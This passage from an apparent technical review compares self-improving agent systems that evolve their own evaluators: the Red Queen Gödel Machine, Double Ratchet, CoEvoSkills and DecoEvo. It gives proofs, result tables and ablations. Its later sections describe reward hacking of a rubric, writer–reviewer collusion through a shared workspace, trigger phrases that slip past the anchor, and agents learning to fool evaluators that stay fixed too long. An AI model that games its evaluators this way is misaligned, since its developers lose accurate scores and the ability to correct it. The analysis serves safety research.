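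*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η.

If η = 0.03, a reviewer with a true score of 0.80 might have a measured score of 0.77, while a challenger with a true score of 0.75 has a measured score of 0.78. The challenger wins, and the true score falls by 0.05, within the limit of 0.06. The limit applies to each replacement separately, so five replacements could in principle lower the true score by 0.30.

If every evaluator judges the whole anchor and always gives the same verdict on the same item, the comparison is exact. Each replacement then raises the anchor score by at least one item, so an anchor of 100 items allows at most 100 replacements, and a replaced evaluator can never return. But evaluators did return in the main coding run, where 11 replacements involved only eight different evaluators. This could be because scores were estimated from growing samples, or because a second criterion, described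 below, changed at each replacement.

The other bound limits how much old work is judged again. Checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a run of 1,000 evaluations, the last checkpoint is at 512, and new evaluators redo at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 results in total. With a checkpoint after every evaluation, the total could reach 500,500. In general, if each checkpoint comes ρ times as late as the one before, a run of *B* evaluations redoes at most ρ*B*/(ρ − 1) results, or 2*B* when ρ = 2.

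### Results in coding

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a baseline that combines HyperAgents with the Huxley search and keeps its evaluators fixed. One benchmark was DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software engineering tasks, 28 of which they held out for the final test. Both searches used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. Coding already has reliable tests, so the evolving code reviewer provided an additional score.

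| Reasoning effort in the final test | Red Queen coder | Baseline coder | GPT-6 Astra in a standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82.1% | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| Medium | 85.7% | 78.6% | 76.8% |
| High | 85.7% | 82.1% | 83.0% |

With 28 tasks, 82.1% is 23 passes and 75.0% is 21. The approximate 95% intervals are 64% to 92% and 57% to 87%, so the two-task difference could easily be due to chance. Each figure also comes from a single search.

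The reviewers' verdicts probably contributed little to the difference. The search had produced its best coder after only three of the 11 replacements, and every reviewer before the last accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues say that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. Work on the reviewer may also have improved the coder directly, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed code that both use.

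On Polyglot, a set of shorter programming exercises, the Red Queen coder passed 71.7% of 166 held-out tasks and the baseline coder 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. The Red Queen search found its coder with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. The post attributes this to the reviewer, which takes one query, while a full test takes a long series of edits and tool calls.

Another experiment repeated each search five times, but changed the tasks during the search rather than the evaluator. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and one version gradually added obstacles. The final test was to write rewards for jumping, which the agents had not practised. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without. The average score was 0.365 with obstacles (standard deviation 0.053) and 0.306 without (standard deviation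 0.128).

### Results in papers and proofs

The largest reported gains are in paper writing. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers judged all of them.

| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, five times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| HyperAgents | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Baseline's reviewer | 64% | 81% | 86% |
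| Red Queen's own reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% ± 4.0 | 38.8% ± 4.8 | 40.5% ± 4.8 |

The panel includes a reviewer from the same search as the Red Queen writer, but the gain remains without that reviewer, with averages of 25.7% for the baseline and 43.7% for the best Red Queen writer. The intervals allow for chance differences between papers but not between searches, and each system had only one search. The reviewers disagree so widely that acceptance by this panel is weak evidence of quality. No human judged the papers, so the writers may simply have learned what makes language models accept a paper.

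The differences in proof writing are within the margin of error. Three AI graders scored proofs of 20 problems from 0 to 7. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, a hand-designed prover 4.07 and the baseline 3.73, each with a standard error of about 0.4. Without the Red Queen system's own grader, the averages were 4.03, 4.08 and 3.60. The hand-designed prover earned full marks on 55% of gradings, compared with 48% for the best Red Queen prover.

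Four further runs, with a cheaper model but the same number of evaluations, tested which parts of the method matter for paper reviewing.

| Version | Reviewer's accuracy on the anchor |
|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% ± 10.3 |
| No adversarial pool | 91.2% ± 7.4 |
| No erasure | 92.9% ± 10.8 |
| Fixed reviewer | 78.2% ± 4.4 |

Replacing the reviewer clearly helped. The fixed reviewer ended up accepting all 75 papers that the search used to score its final writer, which is a case of disengagement. The evidence for erasure is weaker. As its designers intended, erasure lastingly changed the ranking of agents after a replacement. Without erasure, the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new order. But the run without erasure produced a reviewer that was about as accurate, so the experiment does not show that the new ranking was better.

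### A reviewer equally strict on human and AI papers

The baseline's reviewer accepted 45% of human papers and 64% to 86% of the AI writers' papers. To correct this leniency, Iacob and colleagues added the adversarial pool. When a reviewer is replaced, the AI-written papers it had accepted go into the pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. Accuracy on good human papers counts for half of a reviewer's score, accuracy on bad human papers for a quarter, and rejection of papers in the pool for a quarter.

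The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the Red Queen writers. It was 80% accurate on 100 held-out human papers, while the reviewer it replaced was 84% accurate and the baseline's reviewer was 88% accurate. Human reviewers had accepted 50 of those papers. These figures imply that the new reviewer wrongly rejected 19 of the 50, while its predecessor wrongly rejected 12.

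Equal acceptance rates would be the right target only if the human and AI papers were equally good, and nobody measured that. Every AI paper in the pool also counts as bad. On DeepSWE, the pool held patches the old reviewers had accepted. Many of these were probably correct, since most of the patches that reviewers judged passed the tests. Rewarding rejection may help explain why the final code reviewer accepted only 35% of the patches that passed and 21% of those that failed.

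The pool resembles a hall of fame for tests that fooled earlier evaluators, but it keeps only those that fooled the most recent one. A later evaluator could therefore stop rejecting an older trick without losing points, unless the anchor includes that trick.

### Double Ratchet

The Red Queen Gödel Machine needs about a hundred labelled examples for each evaluator. Double Ratchet, the system in *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses only ten. It evolves an agent's skills, which are reusable instructions for a kind of task, along with the metric that scores them. The metric combines small detectors that each look for one kind of fault, so people can read it and see why an output lost points. The search for a metric favours combinations that agree with the ten labelled examples and with a consensus over unlabelled outputs.

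A search over many metrics can easily find one that matches ten labelled items by luck. If the labels are pass or fail, a metric that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. A search through 2,000 such metrics would have an 86% chance of finding at least one that does. Double Ratchet therefore audits the metric on a separate set of labelled items that the search never uses.

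Zhang and colleagues tested Double Ratchet on writing programs, querying company databases and writing reports. They compared its gains with those of the same skill search using correct answers or, where none existed, the best available rubric. Double Ratchet achieved 88% to 110% of those gains on held-out tasks. For example, if correct answers raised a success rate from 50% to 60%, a gain in this range would raise it to between 58.8% and 61%. The comparison is less informative for reports, because a rubric can be wrong.

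The reports also produced a case of reward hacking, in which the evolved skills came to exploit the rubric. An independent judge detected the problem, which the metric's own scores had not revealed, so the repair depended on a check from outside the loop. Adding a single detector was enough to fix it. Another, task-aware judge then preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

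When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tie the metric to the anchor, the metric collapsed into what they call a vacuous detector, which no longer provides useful information. Consensus alone can't prevent this, since detectors that never report a fault always agree. The language models that Pu and colleagues rewarded for agreeing with themselves failed in a similar way. Removing the rules for adding and retiring parts of the metric did not cause a collapse, which suggests the anchor was the more important safeguard.

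### Weaker anchors: CoEvoSkills and DecoEvo

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the evaluator much less information. A language model writes a skill, and a separate session of the same model, the verifier, writes tests for the skill's output without seeing how the skill was made. When the skill passes all the verifier's tests, a hidden set of correct tests returns only a pass or a fail. After a fail, the verifier has to write harder tests without knowing what went wrong. The search can use the hidden tests up to five times per task.

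On 85 professional tasks, agents with these skills passed 71.1%, compared with 53.5% with skills written by people and 30.6% with none. Without the verifier, the same search reached 41.1% in a single run. The same hidden tests guided the search and produced the final scores, so these results are weak evidence of how the agents would perform on new tasks.

One task, finding a planet's orbital period, shows how the verifier can wrongly pass or fail an answer. At first it allowed a 1% error and passed an answer too imprecise for the hidden tests. Later it calculated 3.24158 days with a crude method and failed the agent's more accurate answer of 3.24156. The verifier's tests stay fixed until the skill passes them all, so the agent has to satisfy a mistaken test before the hidden tests can override it.

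Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DecoEvo*, do without trusted labels during the search. One set of instructions tells a model how to answer questions, and another tells it how to write a rubric for each question. A change to the rubric instructions must improve at least one of two measures without making the other much worse:

- Coverage is how well the rubric includes what the task requires, as judged by an auditor that sees neither the answers nor their scores.
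- Discrimination is how often the rubric separates pairs of answers that an earlier rubric had scored almost equally. A judge picks the better answer of each pair before seeing the rubric, and the new rubric must give that answer a clearly higher score.

In a control version, the system kept changes to the rubric instructions based on how well the current answers scored. This encourages collusion, because an easier rubric raises the score just as a better answer does. The table shows GPT-4o's results, averaged over five runs, on HealthBench, a test of medical advice with its own official grader.

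| Version | Official score |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 40.9 |
| Answers improve, rubric instructions fixed | 41.7 |
| Both change, rubrics selected by answer scores | 40.3 |
| Both change, rubrics selected by coverage and discrimination | 45.3 |

The control's official score rose and then fell, though it still scored 89 out of 100 on its own rubrics at the end. DecoEvo's rubrics also came closest to the official ones, which weren't available during the search. These are good results for a system without an anchor. But the same model writes the answers, the rubrics and the audits, so a fault it can't detect could go unnoticed in all three.

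### What the anchor guarantees and where it stops

With exact comparisons, the Red Queen Gödel Machine guarantees that its evaluators make monotonic progress on the anchor. This blocks the simplest form of collusion, in which one edit to the workspace shared by a writer and a reviewer could make the reviewer accept everything the writer produces. Accepting everything would not raise the reviewer's score on the anchor, which consists of other people's papers, half of which deserve rejection.

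Subtler collusion can survive. A reviewer might judge human papers well but accept any paper that contains a certain phrase. If no anchor paper contains the phrase, this flaw won't lower the reviewer's score, and writers that use the phrase will spread. The adversarial pool can penalise this only after another reviewer has replaced this one. The writers also aren't guaranteed to improve steadily, because the standard the search judges them by changes every time the reviewer changes.

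The anchor also limits how good the evaluator can become. Suppose a challenger can detect invented data, but no anchor paper contains any. If it is otherwise identical to the current reviewer, the two tie and the current reviewer stays. If the challenger gets even one more anchor paper wrong, it loses. Moya and colleagues proved that only outside information can reveal a grader's mistakes. An anchor provides such information, but only about mistakes that its own items can expose, and its labels may be wrong. In their post, Iacob and colleagues suggest moving the anchor "from target to guardrail" and adding other objectives. Someone then has to decide what those objectives should reward, just as someone chose the pool's assumption that AI papers are bad.

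Zong and colleagues cite the Red Queen Gödel Machine as a step towards systems whose method of evolving can itself evolve. The evaluators change, but people still choose the anchor, the replacement rule and the checkpoint schedule, and the agents can't edit these.

### Accuracy or distinctions

Pareto coevolution rewards tests for the distinctions they make between candidates, whereas the Red Queen Gödel Machine rewards evaluators for accuracy on the anchor. The two can conflict, as in this invented case with papers from ten current writers:

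| Reviewer | Accuracy on the anchor | Accepts | Distinctions between writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 85% | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Y | 80% | 5 of 10 | 25 |

The Red Queen Gödel Machine would choose X, which gives the search nothing to select on. The DeepSWE run came close to this. Over the first three replacements, the reviewer's cautious anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.22, yet the reviewers still accepted nearly every patch. On patches that both the final reviewer and an earlier one had judged, the final reviewer accepted 19% of the failing patches and 47% of the passing ones, while the earlier reviewers accepted 85% and 89%. With passing and failing patches weighted equally, accuracy rose from 52% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

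Rewarding distinctions alone would be no safer, since a reviewer that decided at random would also score well. DecoEvo counts only distinctions that agree with a separate judge's preference, which helps to the extent that the judge is right. An obvious combination would be to require a minimum accuracy on the anchor and then choose the evaluator that best separates the current agents. Neither DecoEvo nor the Red Queen Gödel Machine tests this combination.

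### Whether rarer updates can keep pace

Doubling the gap between checkpoints keeps computing costs down, but it also gives agents increasingly long periods to adapt to the same evaluator. KataGo's defeats show that a persistent opponent can learn to beat a program that stays frozen. The main runs outside DeepSWE had a budget of 12,288 evaluations with the last checkpoint at 8,192, so the evaluator stayed fixed for the final third. In a run of a million evaluations, it would stay fixed for the last 48%. If agents need about 1,000 evaluations to find and spread a way of fooling an evaluator, the early epochs are too short for that, but every epoch that starts after evaluation 1,000 is long enough.

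Iacob and colleagues think the schedule helps because it gives later, better evaluators longer to shape the search. The long runs show little evidence of this so far. In paper writing, five times as much search raised acceptance from 38.8% to 40.5%, well within the margin of error. On DeepSWE, the search found its best coder after 587 million tokens and no better one in the next 2.3 billion, even though its strictest reviewer appeared during that time. The baseline also stopped improving early, so the tasks or the model may have limited both.

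More frequent checkpoints might be practical. With a checkpoint every 1,000 evaluations, a run of 12,288 would redo at most 78,000 results, about five times the maximum under doubling. The actual number would be lower, because the system rejudges old work only when the search returns to it. The published ablations remove replacement, the pool and erasure but keep the same kind of schedule. DecoEvo reviews its rubric instructions at regular intervals and also whenever several changes in a row fail to improve the answers, so its evaluator can change when progress stalls. However, the second trigger would miss an agent whose score keeps rising because it has learned to fool the evaluator.
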